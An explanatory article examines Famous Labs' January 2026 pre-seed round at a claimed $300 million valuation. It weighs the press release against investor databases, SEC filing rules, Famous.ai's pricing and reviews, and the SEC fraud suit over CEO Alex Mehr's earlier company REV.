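# Famous Labs' January 2026 pre-seed round at a $300 million valuation

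## What Famous Labs announced

Famous Labs is a software company in Miami, Florida, that makes generative AI products. One, Famous.ai, turns a description in ordinary language into a working application. Another, SuperCool, produces documents, images, video and music from a written prompt. In January 2026 the company announced that it had closed a pre-seed round at a $300 million valuation, led by the venture capital firm Impellent Ventures. It said its annual revenue run rate was $32 million.

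Nearly everything public about the round comes from a single press release, which the company issued twice. Famous Labs (2026) first sent it through EZ Newswire, a paid distribution service, at 12:59 p.m. on 21 January, and then through a second service, TMX Newsfile, at 5:27 the next morning (Famous Labs, 2026). The wording is almost identical, and in both versions the company announces the round "today". The dates therefore show when Famous Labs announced the round, but the date it closed is unknown.

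A pre-seed round is usually a start-up's first sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outside investors. Many companies have no revenue at that point, and some have no product. The term has no legal definition. Famous Labs already had several products on sale and reported monthly revenue in the millions of dollars, so the label is odd unless it means only that this was the company's first outside money. According to Preqin's *Famous Labs*, an entry in a database of private investments, the company was founded in 2023 and its legal name is Deal.ai Inc. The release doesn't cover how the company paid its expenses before 2026 or whether it had earlier investors.

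The lead investor in a round negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. Any other investors generally join on the same terms, so one negotiation largely determines the price. Impellent is a small firm. Fundable's *Impellent Ventures* lists 12 investments, seven of them as lead, and a staff of ten at most. Teaserclub's *Impellent Ventures*, another database entry, places the firm in Rochester, New York, dates it to 2018 and describes it as an investor in pre-seed and seed rounds (seed is the stage after pre-seed).

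Impellent said it led the round because of the company's traction with customers, its "revenue profile" and the breadth of its platforms. Philip Beauregard, a partner at the firm, said that "the numbers validate that this shift is already underway", referring to a change in how people create things with AI. The only number about the business in the release is the run rate. Beauregard also spoke of growth, but Famous Labs published no earlier revenue figure, so readers cannot calculate a growth rate. He may well have seen earlier figures, since investors normally ask for accounts before they invest. He was also speaking as someone who had just invested, and his comments appeared in the company's own promotional release.

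Chief executive Alex Mehr described the products as a step beyond chatbots. "Most AI today is still trapped in explanation mode," he said, adding that his company's systems carry out the work. Mehr settled a fraud suit over his earlier company without admitting the allegations; the suit did not concern Famous Labs. Famous Labs plans to spend the money on faster product development, winning more business from large organisations, and infrastructure for what it calls real-time creation at scale. It gave no budget or date for any of these plans.

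### What a valuation of $300 million means

Famous Labs did not say how much it raised at the $300 million valuation, and readers need that sum to judge how much weight to give the valuation. Investors in a round buy part of a company, and the valuation is the price for the whole company implied by what they paid. Paying $30 million for a tenth of a company implies a $300 million valuation, and so does paying $300,000 for a thousandth, but the second investor has risked only a hundredth as much money on that price being right.

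It is also unclear whether the $300 million figure includes the new money. A hypothetical company that raises $2 million "at a $10 million valuation" would be valued at $10 million after the round if that figure includes the investment, or $12 million if it doesn't.

- If $10 million is the pre-money valuation, the company is worth $12 million once the cash is in the bank. The investors hold 2/12 of it, or 16.7%.
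- If $10 million is the post-money valuation, the cash is already in the figure. The investors have priced the existing business at $8 million, and they hold 2/10, or 20%.

Preqin describes Famous Labs' $300 million valuation as post-money, but the word does not appear in the release. A post-money valuation equals the pre-money valuation plus the new investment. The distinction hardly matters if the company raised $1 million. If it had raised $50 million, the investors would own 14.3% if the valuation were pre-money and 16.7% if it were post-money.

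Both readings apply only if Impellent bought shares. Many start-ups at this stage instead use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. A SAFE often includes a valuation cap, the highest valuation at which the investor's money can convert into shares.

Suppose the invented company has 10 million shares, and an investor puts $100,000 into a SAFE with a $10 million cap. (These sums ignore the new shares that the SAFE creates.) A year later the company sells shares at a valuation of $20 million, or $2 each. The cap limits the SAFE investor's price to $1, so the $100,000 becomes 100,000 shares worth $200,000. If the later sale instead values the company at $5 million, or 50 cents a share, the cap has no effect. The SAFE investor converts at 50 cents like everyone else and receives 200,000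 shares, still worth $100,000. Someone who had spent $100,000 on shares outright at the $10 million valuation would have 100,000 shares worth $50,000, half of what they paid.

An investor loses much less by agreeing to too high a cap than by paying too high a price, so a high cap is easier to accept. Founders nonetheless often quote the cap as their company's valuation. Famous Labs did not disclose which instrument it used. If Impellent bought shares, it paid a price that implies a $300 million valuation. If it signed a SAFE with a cap, $300 million may be only the cap, with the share price still to be set.

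### The revenue figure

Famous Labs' $32 million figure is a run rate, which scales the revenue of a short recent period up to a year. The company did not identify the period, and it did not claim to have earned $32 million in any year. Its revenue for the period would have been about $2.7 million if it used a month, or $8 million if it used a quarter.

A run rate is a reasonable figure for a young business to report, since last year's total would understate its current sales. SuperCool did not yet have a full year of sales, because Famous Labs (2025) announced its launch on 27 October 2025, less than three months before the funding release.

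A run rate is also easy to inflate when a company is this new. A launch or a discount can produce one unusually good month, and multiplying by twelve treats that month as typical. How a company counts prepaid subscriptions matters even more. If a service sells $1.2 million of annual subscriptions in one month and customers pay in advance, counting the cash gives a run rate of $14.4 million. Spreading the sales over the year of service gives $100,000 a month, or a run rate of $1.2 million. Careful companies avoid the problem by reporting annual recurring revenue, which counts only continuing subscriptions and spreads prepayments over their term. Famous Labs used the looser phrase "annual revenue runrate" and did not define it.

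The release attributes the revenue to the company's "AI-native platforms" without breaking it down by product, and names only Famous.ai and SuperCool. An undated profile, Analytics Insight's *How Famous Labs Is Expanding Its Autonomous Creation Ecosystem*, lists three more: Deal.ai for business workflows, LeadFalcon for sales and Heisenberg for drug discovery.

### What the company left out

The most conspicuous omission from the release is the sum raised, which StartupIntros (2026), a website that tracks financings, lists as $20 million. Famous Labs also named no investor other than Impellent, so it is unclear whether there were others. It described its customers as creators, founders, agencies and enterprises but did not say how many it had, and it gave no figure for profit or loss. Profitability matters more here than it would for most software firms because each use of an AI product incurs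 computing costs, so revenue can grow quickly while every sale loses money.

Private companies have no general duty to publish details of their funding, and most start-ups withhold some, though not always the same ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Unto Labs, a blockchain start-up, had raised $14.4 million across a pre-seed and a seed round, and gave the lead investor in each and the valuation of $140 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Apoha, which builds AI models for designing new materials, had raised $36 million over two rounds but would not disclose its valuation. For each::labs, a generative media company with a run rate of $20 million, Stanciuc (2026), in *Generative media startup each::labs raises $7M seed co-led by the EBRD*, gave the sum and both co-leads, Revo Capital and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

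Three cases are a small sample, but founders have a reason to disclose the sum raised and withhold the valuation, because the company already has the money, while its next round may fail to match the valuation. Famous Labs did the opposite, putting the valuation in its headline and not disclosing the sum. It may have wanted to hide from competitors how much cash it had, or it may have raised an amount that would have looked small beside $300 million. Nothing in the release supports one explanation over the other.

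### What a paid press release is evidence of

A company writes its own press release, or hires someone to write it, and pays a service to distribute it. The release is excellent evidence of what the company claimed and when, so Famous Labs cannot now deny having put its run rate at $32 million in January 2026. The company is also under some pressure to be honest, since US securities fraud law covers private companies as well as listed ones. The release's value as evidence that the figures are right depends on what the distributor checks.

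TMX Newsfile's *Terms and Conditions of Service* make the customer responsible for the substance and accuracy of a release, even one that Newsfile has reviewed, edited or written. EZ Newswire, by contrast, puts every submission through automated and human review, partly for factual accuracy, and prohibits misleading earnings claims, according to its *Content Guidelines*. In a promotional guide, *How to Publish a Press Release on Reuters and Fortune*, the company adds that its editors verify that the copy is "factual and substantiated".

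The Famous Labs release therefore received some checking. An editor could have confirmed that both firms exist and that the people quoted work for them, but not the two central figures, revenue and valuation, without further documents. Confirming a private company's revenue requires accounts or bank records, and confirming its valuation requires the investment contract. EZ Newswire does not mention inspecting any of these, and neither service claims to audit its clients.

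The source line of the Newsfile version reads "PRNews OU" rather than "Famous Labs". Newsfile lets its customers choose the name that appears there, and PRNews OU seems to be an agency that places releases for others. TMX Newsfile's *PRNews OU* lists releases from the same month for a Los Angeles jeweller, a Florida painting contractor and an airport taxi service. "OÜ" is the Estonian abbreviation for a private limited company. The name and the country suggest that the agency is the firm behind PRNEWS.IO, a marketplace for sponsored articles profiled by e-Residency, the Estonian government's programme for foreign entrepreneurs. Companies commonly use such agencies, and doing so has no bearing on whether the figures are true.

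Copies of a press release can easily pass for news coverage, but sites that repeat the $300 million figure from the release are not independent sources for it. The website of the Mammoth Times, a local newspaper, carries the Famous Labs (2026) announcement with "Newsfile" in place of an author's name. A month before the funding news, Famous Labs' *SuperCool Launches Integrated Image, Video, and Music Generation* (2025) appeared in the press release section of fortune.com under EZ Newswire's byline. EZ Newswire sells this service for $500 to $2,225 a release, depending on the outlets chosen, and states in its guide that a release on Reuters.com is not a story by a Reuters journalist.

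Web searches found no independent report of the round by an established news outlet, and no article by a journalist who had questioned Famous Labs or Impellent about the deal or seen a document from it. The searches turned up copies of the release, database entries and promotional profiles, but could have missed a story behind a paywall. The Analytics Insight profile praises the company's strategy at length but never mentions the financing. It refers to a "recent USA Today feature" on Famous Labs without giving a title or date, and the material it repeats from that feature is about the company's products.

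## What investor databases and securities filings record

Famous Labs' press release did not say how much the company raised. The sum might appear in investment databases or in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Filings are listed under a company's legal name, here Deal.ai Inc. Preqin, an investment database, names Alex Mehr as the company's founder.

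Deal.ai previously sold AI tools to marketing and consulting firms. VCBacked's *Deal.ai Inc* (2026), an entry in a database of start-ups, describes a platform that helps businesses launch or expand marketing and consulting services, including white-label software that customers resell under their own brand. The company later added Famous.ai and SuperCool, and by October 2025 it was trading as Famous Labs. Neither database mentions a merger or an acquisition, so Famous.ai's parent appears to be the original company under a new name. It still uses the name Deal.ai for one of its products.

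### The sum raised

The databases disagree about the money.

| Database | Sum raised | Round | Valuation | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preqin | Undisclosed | Pre-seed, January 2026 | $300 million post-money | Impellent Ventures |
| StartupIntros | $20 million | Pre-seed, 22 January 2026 | Blank | Philip H. Beauregard |
| VCBacked | $30 million | Seed, April 2026 | None given | None given |

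None of these entries shows a source. Preqin's profile closely matches the press release, including the three planned uses of the money, so it is probably based on the release. Preqin invites companies to contribute data, so Famous Labs may have supplied the word "post-money", or Preqin may treat a valuation as post-money when nobody specifies.

The $20 million figure is harder to trace. StartupIntros dates the round to 22 January, when the Newsfile version of the release came out, but the release gives no amount. The site also lists the lead investor as Beauregard, the Impellent partner quoted in the release, instead of his firm, a mistake often made by software that extracts names from text. Another StartupIntros entry, *Linda AI Pre-Seed* (2026), lists a $307 million pre-seed round, also without a source. A few AI companies have raised first rounds that large, but $3.07 million would be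 far more usual at this stage. The $20 million figure could still be right, but the site's unsourced entry is not enough to rely on.

VCBacked says in its *Methodology* that every round has at least one verifiable public source, such as a company announcement or a regulatory filing, and that it checks the amount and lead investor for consistency. Yet its Deal.ai entry lists no lead investor or round date. The page's suggested citation is dated 15 April 2026, so "April" may only be when VCBacked created or updated the entry.

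A separate seed round in April is possible, but VCBacked also gives the company's total funding as $30 million, which leaves nothing for January. The site may have left out the January round because it had no figure for it, or it may have listed that round under the wrong date. It may also have used an SEC filing, which would explain why it gives the company's legal name but no investor. An error is just as plausible, since $30 million is exactly a tenth of the advertised valuation and someone may have misplaced a zero.

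If the investors bought shares, the size of their stake depends more on whether they invested $20 million or $30 million than on whether the $300 million valuation was pre-money or post-money. At $300 million post-money, $20 million buys 6.7% of the company and $30 million buys 10%. At $300 million pre-money, the stakes are 6.25% (20/320) and 9.1% (30/330).

These percentages assume that investors paid the January price. A separate April round could have had any valuation. With a SAFE capped at $300 million, the percentages would be closer to a minimum, because a lower valuation in a later sale would increase them.

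### Whether Impellent could have paid for the round

Impellent Ventures usually invests far less than $20 million. NFX's *Investing Profile* for David Brown, the firm's managing partner, lists a range of $250,000 to $1.5 million and a preferred amount of $500,000. Angels Partners, an investor directory, also gives $1.5 million as the upper limit for a first investment. At a $300 million valuation, $1.5 million buys 0.5% of the company, and $500,000 buys about 0.17%.

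The firm's recent deals fit that range. Tech.eu, a technology news site with a funding database, lists two rounds that Impellent joined in Lithuania: €2 million for Evergrowth in February 2024 and €1.2 million for Kashimi in September 2025. These totals include all investors, so Impellent's own share was smaller.

Brown and Dennis DeLeo, a former Kodak executive, launched Impellent's fund in Rochester shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Rochester Beacon's *How change creates opportunity* (2020). The databases date the firm to 2018. By June 2020 Impellent had backed eight start-ups, three of them in upstate New York. Brown told the paper that he looked for businesses that needed little capital up front and had a potential US market of at least $2 billion. In Beta Boom's *David Brown Explains How a 'Ready Player One' Ethos is Shaped Impellent* (2025), an interview with another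 early-stage investor, he said Impellent aimed to help founders outside the main technology centres and saw more than 5,000 proposals a year.

On Dealroom, a database where firms can manage their own profiles, Impellent describes itself as focused on the East Coast but willing to invest nationally. Its other holdings include the National Cycling League, Allure Security Technology, EnFi and OneScreen.AI, according to Fundable. A Miami software company with paying customers would fit among these holdings, though a $20 million investment would be out of place.

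The size of Impellent's funds is uncertain. Free Startup Funding Database's *Impellent Ventures II, LP*, which draws on SEC filings, gives a fund size of $75 million, with $57 million still available to invest, both as of November 2021. Unicorn Nest, another database, puts a fund from the same month at $25 million.

A Form D filing could explain the discrepancy between these numbers. Venture funds, like start-ups, often file this form with the SEC when they sell stakes to investors. It lists the amount a fund hopes to raise and the amount it has yet to raise, but not its uninvested cash. If $75 million was the target and $57 million was still to be raised, the fund had collected only $18 million when it filed and could have finished at $25 million. Only the original filing could confirm this.

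On the smaller figure, a $20 million investment would have used 80% of the fund, and a $30 million investment would have exceeded it. Even with a full $75 million, $20 million would have been 27% of the fund. Either share would be highly unusual, because venture funds spread their money across many companies, expecting most to fail. By January 2026, the fund had also had four years to invest in other companies.

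Impellent may have had a newer fund to invest from. Private Equity International's *Impellent Ventures overview* lists a fund that began raising in August 2025, and Preqin lists one that has reached its first close, meaning it has enough commitments to begin investing. Neither source gives a size. Preqin puts Impellent's staff at four, which does not suggest a firm managing hundreds of millions of dollars.

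Impellent could also have led the round mostly with outside money by setting up a special-purpose vehicle, a fund that collects money from investors for a single deal. DeLeo knew the method because his previous firm, Trillium Group, made a series of special-purpose investments alongside its three main funds. If the round came to $20 million or more, other investors almost certainly contributed, either through such a vehicle or directly, without being named by Famous Labs. If Impellent invested alone and kept to its usual limit, the whole round at the $300 million valuation was $1.5 million or less.

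The databases disagree about Impellent's investments, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them. Fundable lists 12 investments, seven of them as lead. Unicorn Nest lists 17, with one as lead, and PipeSeed lists more than 18 companies and five rounds led. Different dates and definitions may explain some of the gap, but none of these sites appears to have a complete list.

### What a Form D would disclose

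A securities filing could resolve some of the uncertainty about the round. A company that sells securities in the United States must register the sale with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Registration is too slow and expensive for most start-ups, so they commonly rely on Regulation D, a set of SEC rules for private sales. Its most widely used provision, Rule 506(b), lets a company raise any amount from accredited investors (people and institutions above certain levels of wealth or income) as long as it does not advertise the offering. A company can lose the exemption if it or its officers are subject to certain court orders.

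A company using Regulation D files a short notice on Form D. Newest Business, a directory that tracks these notices, calls them a "highly reliable indicator of private funding activity" in its *Methodology*. The company supplies the figures, and the SEC doesn't audit them before publication. But a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, so a company has more reason to be careful with a Form D than with a database profile.

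The notice is due 15 days after the first sale, which occurs when the first investor becomes bound to invest. If Impellent committed on 21 January, the notice was due on 5 February; an earlier commitment would have made it due sooner. A notice filed in April for a January sale would have been late unless it amended an earlier one.

Innolope's *FirmPilot AI, Inc* summarises a notice from another Miami AI company. FirmPilot filed the notice on 11 March 2026 and reported selling $11,549,991 of a $15,550,000 offering. It also listed two executives, one of whom is also a director, and four other directors. A database that recorded the size of the offering instead of the amount sold would overstate what FirmPilot had raised by about $4 million. The same mistake could produce both a $20 million and a $30 million entry for one Famous Labs round, but this is only a guess without the filing.

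Companies also state on Form D how many investors have put money in, which would show whether Impellent was alone. They record the type of security too, which might show whether Famous Labs sold shares or a SAFE. Revenue is reported in broad bands based on the last completed financial year. A tick in the band from just over $25 million to $100 million would mean that Famous Labs had earned more than $25 million in a full year, a much stronger claim than a run rate. Companies can decline to disclose their revenue, and some of the April 2026 filers listed by DisclosureQuest, a site that tabulates new filings, did so.

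The form has no field for the valuation or the price per share, and it does not require the names of outside investors unless they become directors or promoters of the company. Even a complete notice from Deal.ai Inc. would therefore not confirm the $300 million valuation. It would show the amount raised, which is missing, and readers could then calculate the stake implied by the company's valuation.

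### The search for a filing

Web searches found no Form D under the names Deal.ai Inc. or Famous Labs. The searches did not cover the index of EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, so Deal.ai Inc. may have filed one that they missed.

Even if a full search of EDGAR found nothing, a sale could still have taken place. Regulation D is optional. The Securities Act of 1933 separately exempts sales that involve no public offering, and a company relying on that exemption alone does not have to file a Form D with the SEC. A sale to one or a few venture firms can qualify. Some start-ups choose this route because a Form D would make public the amount they raised.

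Other companies file late or not at all. This breaks an SEC rule, but they do not lose the Rule 506 exemption for that alone, so the sale can still be lawful. The seller might also have been a holding company with a different name, which neither search term would find. If Impellent signed a SAFE, Famous Labs may not have filed yet. Some founders wait until they sell shares to file, although a SAFE is a security and the 15 days run from its sale.

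## What the products and their prices say about the revenue

Famous Labs' accounts are private, but it sells its products publicly and lists prices for one of them, Famous.ai. Those prices give a rough idea of how many customers the company would need for a $32 million run rate.

### How Famous.ai builds an app

A Famous.ai user describes what they want in ordinary language and chooses between a website, a mobile app and a crypto project, which is software that runs partly on a blockchain. They can upload images to guide the design and choose whether to keep the project private. HostAdvice's *Famous.ai Review 2026* gives the fullest account of what happens next. The reviewer asked for an app to track health habits, and within seconds Famous.ai expanded the request into a plan with a database, goals and streaks, push notifications, progress charts, data export, and login by email, Google or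 Apple.

Once the reviewer confirmed the plan, the software wrote the interface in React and TypeScript, standard tools for web development. A running log showed each file as it appeared, and the software corrected small errors in its own code. The build took less than ten minutes. Users can then preview the app and ask for changes in the chat, such as a dark theme, or edit the code. Famous.ai saves a checkpoint at each major change so users can go back if something breaks.

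Apps built with Famous.ai store their data in Supabase, another company's database and login service. The user links a Supabase account, and Famous.ai sets up the tables and login system there. Payments go through Stripe, a payment processor. To add subscriptions, the reviewer typed a one-line request, chose a database and pasted in three keys from a Stripe account. Famous.ai then wrote the checkout and billing code. The review doesn't describe a test purchase, so it is unclear whether the checkout could take a payment.

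Clicking "Publish" put the habit tracker online at a free web address. Paying customers can use their own domain, and anyone can export the code and host it elsewhere. Famous.ai also offers to publish apps to the Apple and Google app stores. Customers need their own store accounts and must meet each store's rules, according to AI Agent Store's *Famous.ai*, a directory entry based on the company's website as of 12 November 2026.

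### What the reviewers found

The habit tracker worked on the first attempt, with a dashboard, charts and a notifications centre, and the HostAdvice reviewer found no serious errors. The main weakness was the visual editor, which lets users change a design by clicking on it, because some small adjustments still required editing the code.

HostAdvice's *Famous.ai vs Lovable (2026)*, a later comparison with a rival app builder, describes the same habit tracker down to the file names, so the two pages effectively report one test. The test probably dates from 2025, because the earlier page lists prices per message and Famous.ai had switched to a different pricing system by late November of that year.

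The comparison also makes some criticisms. Connecting an app to anything other than Supabase or Stripe gives mixed results, because it depends on the AI reading the other service's documentation correctly. Famous.ai offered no shared accounts for teams and had not publicly confirmed any independent security audit, both of which large organisations usually want. In January Famous Labs named enterprises among the customers behind its revenue, and it may well serve some under private contracts, but the product on public sale suits people working alone.

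In *Famous.ai Review*, Tyler (2025) tested a mobile app for tracking employees' holidays and sick leave. A single prompt produced a working calendar, a form for requesting time off and a manager's view of pending requests, all in the requested brand colours. Tyler had reservations about limited analytics, highly specialised apps and the thin results from vague prompts.

SentiSight.ai, which sells image-recognition software, published *Famous.ai Review* (2026) on 13 February. Its reviewer built something resembling an internal business tool and found that the navigation worked and the screens loaded with structured data. The reviewer warns that developers who want close control over how an app works may find the system restrictive. The review also describes Famous.ai going from prompt to finished app with no approval step, whereas HostAdvice's reviewer had to confirm a plan. Famous.ai may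 have changed between the two tests.

These trials were short. Nobody reported running an app with real users for a month or getting one into an app store, though app store publishing is one of the product's main selling points. The trials are good evidence that Famous.ai works well enough for people to pay for it, but they don't show how many people do.

Some reviewers also have a financial interest. HostAdvice receives money from some of the companies it lists, though it denies that this affects its conclusions. Tyler's page has no statement about fees. Comparisons by competitors deserve the least trust. CodeConductor's *Best Famous Ai Alternative to Build Mobile Apps in 2026*, for example, describes the wrong product, calling Famous.ai a tool for writing blogs and marketing copy.

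Web searches turned up only one user complaint that mentions Famous.ai, and it is mostly about another product. In an undated post on Product Hunt, a site where people launch and review software, Koenig described spending 60,000 credits on a rival app builder, Anything, without finishing his project. He wrote that the pages looked good but the administrator login and the systems behind it did not work properly, and that he had seen "the same issues" with Famous.ai. The post shows no reply from Famous Labs.

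The searches did not cover Trustpilot, a large consumer review site, so complaints may be much more common than these results suggest. Even a long list of complaints would be hard to interpret, because people tend to post when they are delighted or furious, and companies often invite happy customers to leave reviews. Famous Labs has also not said how many customers it has, so the share who complain can't be calculated.

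### SuperCool and Heisenberg

Famous Labs aims SuperCool at people who want finished work, including whole books, which it advertised at the launch. In "Autonomy Mode", the user sets a goal and the system completes the work. In December 2025, Famous Labs added a way to combine text, images, video and music in one project from a single prompt.

The product has since begun to overlap with Famous.ai, though too late to affect the January figure. In September 2026 Supercool (2026), as the business now spells its name, announced a website builder that also makes online stores and simple web apps such as calculators and members' areas. Supercool also lists a separate coding tool. In October Supercool (2026) introduced the "Humanoid", a software agent that logs in to a business's social media accounts, publishes posts, runs advertisements and answers messages. In November Supercool (2026) was promoting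 a way to produce advertisements in bulk, so that a business could try twenty versions before paying to run any.

Web searches found no price for SuperCool. In the September release, the company promises to do the work of a web agency charging $1,000 to $3,000 a month "for a fraction" of the cost, which is too vague to indicate a price. SuperCool may have brought in a large part of the $32 million or very little of it.

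Famous Labs (2026) launched Heisenberg on 12 February to help drug researchers decide which molecules to make next. Software can propose far more candidate molecules than a laboratory can make and test, so Heisenberg ranks them by how much the researchers would learn from each round of laboratory work. It covers the stages from finding a molecule with some useful effect to preparing the chemistry for an application to begin human trials. Famous Labs described the method as combining "quantum-derived molecular insight" with chemical reasoning, and named Ryan Noorbehesht, its head of molecular AI, as the platform's founder. Heisenberg launched three weeks after the funding announcement, so it probably contributed little or nothing to the run rate, unless it already had paying pilot customers.

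### What Famous.ai charges

Famous.ai sells monthly allowances of "build credit", which users spend each time the AI generates or changes something. The free plan gives $1 of credit a day, up to $2 a month, and allows only public projects. The cheapest paid plan, Mini, costs $7 a month or $35 a year. A dozen or so larger plans go up to Cosmos, which costs $3,313 a month and includes $10,000 of credit.

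The monthly prices seem to have been stable, so they are a reasonable guide to what customers paid in January 2026. Tyler listed Mini at $7 and Spark, the next plan up, at $47 in November 2025. HostAdvice gave the same prices in a comparison written after April 2026, and AI Agent Store found Mini still at $7 that November. It is less certain that the discount of about 58% for paying annually was available in January, because the earliest of these pages to mention it is the HostAdvice comparison.

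Famous.ai charges extra to keep an app online, with discounts of 10% to 37% on plans from Spark upwards. Customers can reduce the bill by putting an unused project into "Sleep Mode". Many plans also let them buy more credit when they run out. The reviews don't list hosting rates, so it is unclear how much these charges add to a typical bill.

A customer who pays annually for the Lift-Off plan spends $41 a month and receives $120 of credit. If a dollar of credit cost Famous Labs a dollar in computing, the company would lose $79 a month on a customer who used it all. But Famous Labs decides how much work a dollar of credit buys, so its real cost could be far lower.

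### How many customers $32 million would take

A run rate of $32 million is about $2.67 million a month. That would take about 107,000 customers paying $25 a month each, or 53,000 paying $50. The table repeats the calculation with Famous.ai's actual prices, assuming every customer is on the same plan and nobody pays for extras.

| Plan | Price on monthly billing | Customers needed | Monthly equivalent on annual billing | Customers needed |
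|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | $7 | 381,000 | $2.92 | 914,000 |
| Spark | $47 | 56,700 | $20 | 133,000 |
| Lift-Off | $97 | 27,500 | $41 | 65,000 |
| Cruise | $194 | 13,700 | $81 | 32,900 |

Real customers would be spread across the plans, usually with most on the cheap ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% chose Mini, 30% Spark and 10% Lift-Off. On monthly billing, they would pay an average of $28 a month, and the company would need about 95,000 customers. If they all paid annually, the average would fall to $11.85 a month, and the company would need about 225,000.

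The closest public figure for usage is a count of projects. Lovable (2026), the rival in HostAdvice's comparison, cites a press release saying that users created more than 130,000 projects in Famous.ai's first 90 days. The $32 million run rate works out to $20.51 a month per project. That would be a very high average, since many of the projects were presumably free and one person can start several. But Famous.ai may have had many more users by January, and other products contributed to the run rate.

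Sales to agencies could reduce the number of customers needed. Famous.ai has a white-label option that lets an agency present projects under its own brand, and the company sold software for resale when it was called Deal.ai. If 500 agencies each paid $1,530 a month, the price of the largest plan on HostAdvice's older list, they would bring in $765,000, or 29% of the monthly total. About 68,000 ordinary customers paying an average of $28 would make up the rest.

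Some resale deals involve a large upfront fee, which would inflate a run rate. If 100 agencies each paid a one-off $5,000 in the month that Famous Labs measured, the $500,000 would add $6 million to the annual figure.

At these prices, Famous Labs could plausibly take in the claimed $2.67 million a month if it had tens of thousands of paying Famous.ai customers, some agencies and a popular new media product. It would need either a very large number of small customers or a substantial group of big ones, and it has published no evidence of either.

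### How the same sales could give a lower figure

The number of customers needed also depends on how Famous Labs counted annual plans. If a company collected $1.5 million from monthly subscriptions and sold $1.17 million of annual plans in one month, counting all the cash would give an annual run rate of about $32 million. Spreading the annual plans over 12 months would count only $97,500 of those sales in the first month, for a run rate of about $19.2 million.

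That lower figure assumes the company had sold no annual plans before. If it had also sold $1.17 million of them in each of the previous five months, six months of sales would contribute to the current month's revenue, and the run rate would be $25 million. It would reach $32 million only after a full year of sales at that level. Famous.ai was probably too young for that in January, since *Famous AI*, a directory entry by B12, which sells a competing website builder, gives 2025 as its founding year.

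Counting cash changes the required number of customers just as much. At Spark's annual price of $240, Famous Labs would need 133,000 current subscribers to earn $32 million a year. If it multiplied one month's cash receipts by 12, it could announce the same run rate after selling 11,100 annual plans that month.

Monthly subscription revenue is not entirely secure either, because someone who needs one app may subscribe, build it, export the code and cancel. If a tenth of the hypothetical company's subscribers cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, subscription revenue starting at $1.5 million a month would total about $10.8 million over the year instead of $18 million. A growing company replaces the customers it loses, but it has to keep paying for advertising to do so.

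Audited monthly revenue for late 2025 and early 2026 would answer most of these questions. An auditor would compare sales records with bank receipts and check that the company had counted revenue from prepaid plans in the months they covered. A breakdown by product would show how much revenue came from SuperCool and how much from agencies.

Renewal rates would show whether the revenue lasted. Customers who bought annual plans in 2025 did not have to decide whether to renew until 2026, so the January figure could not reflect those decisions. A low refund total would not necessarily mean customers were satisfied, because HostAdvice lists Famous.ai's payments as non-refundable except where the law requires refunds. Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after the customer disputes it, would be more informative.

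Famous Labs does not appear to have published any of these figures, and web searches found no newer revenue number from the company. The SuperCool releases of September, October and November 2026 do not mention revenue or the number of customers.

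## Court records on the chief executive's earlier company

When Famous Labs announced the round in January 2026, its chief executive, Alex Mehr, was a defendant in a civil fraud suit brought by the SEC. The suit concerned an earlier company, Retail Ecommerce Ventures (REV), not Famous Labs. Mehr settled in November 2026 without admitting the allegations, and the case never went to trial.

Mehr trained as a mechanical engineer. He finished his doctorate in 2003, worked at NASA and founded the dating service Zoosk in 2007, according to *Brand Savior*, the University of Maryland's March 2020 interview with him. Zoosk passed $200 million in annual revenue before its sale, according to *Serial Entrepreneur, Tech Visionary & CEO/Founder of Famous.ai & Deal.ai Alex Mehr*, Dimino's (2025) introduction to a podcast interview.

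The man the SEC sued is the head of Famous Labs. Tubefilter (2025), which covers the online video business, reported that the Mehr in the suit had co-founded Zoosk and said he now ran Famous.ai and Deal.ai. Dimino's introduction, published a month after the SEC sued, lists the same doctorate, NASA job and dating company for the founder of Famous.ai but does not mention REV.

### How REV raised its money

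Mehr founded REV with Tai Lopez, who had become famous for YouTube videos about getting rich. They bought the names of struggling or bankrupt store chains, including Dressbarn, Pier 1 Imports, RadioShack and Stein Mart, and reopened the chains as online shops. Mehr told the university that buying a brand was faster than building one because customers already knew it and only its business model had failed.

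TBPN Digest's *Tai Lopez charged in $122M fraud* (2026), a news summary, gives purchase prices of $5 million for the Dressbarn name, $6 million for Stein Mart and about $31 million for Pier 1. REV raised far more than that, mostly from individuals. Hilton (2026), summarising the SEC's complaint for the trade site InsuranceNewsNet, puts the total at more than $230 million from 660 investors, an average of about $350,000 each.

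Some investors bought unsecured notes, which are loans with no collateral. Others bought membership units, a form of ownership, with a monthly dividend of up to 2.083%. REV offered up to 25% a year on both. At that rate, a brand that took $300,000 from an investor had to pay that investor $75,000 a year before it could keep anything for itself.

The payments stopped in late 2022. On a video call that December, Lopez told investors the companies were in financial ruin. The Central American retailer Unicomer bought RadioShack in 2023, and REV closed in 2024. Tubefilter cites YouTuber Scott Shafer, who said investors took over REV's brands under an agreement that kept them from suing Lopez and Mehr. The SEC was not part of that agreement.

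### What the SEC alleged

The SEC sued Mehr, Lopez and REV's chief operating officer, Maya Burkenroad, in a Florida federal court in September 2025. Its notice of the suit, *Taino Adrian Lopez, Alexander Farhang Mehr, and Maya Rose Burkenroad* (2025), covers about $112 million of the money, which REV raised for eight of its brands between April 2020 and November 2022.

The SEC alleged that Mehr and Lopez misled investors about how well the brands were doing. In a February 2021 email, Lopez allegedly wrote that Dressbarn and Stein Mart were "on fire" and that cash flow was strong. According to the SEC, REV's internal accounts showed that Dressbarn lost $13.7 million in 2020 and $10.7 million in 2021. The agency said some brands had revenue but none made a profit. Retail Dive also reported an allegation that REV and its brands together lost between $3.8 million and $12 million every month in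 the year to October 2022.

The complaint also quotes a November 2022 email in which Mehr allegedly urged people to go "all in" and told them that "the time to get in on REV is now". REV had already stopped paying some investors by then.

The SEC also alleged that the defendants moved at least $5.9 million directly between the companies, although REV had told investors that money raised for one brand would stay with that brand. Hilton notes that the letters of intent REV used with investors let it spend the money on "any general business purposes" of the company and its affiliates, which might have given the defendants a defense at trial.

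The SEC also described at least $5.9 million of the returns that investors received, or at least 5% of the $112 million, as "Ponzi-like". In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and presents the payments as profit, so the business seems healthy until new money runs short. Unlike a pure Ponzi scheme, REV had real shops and sales.

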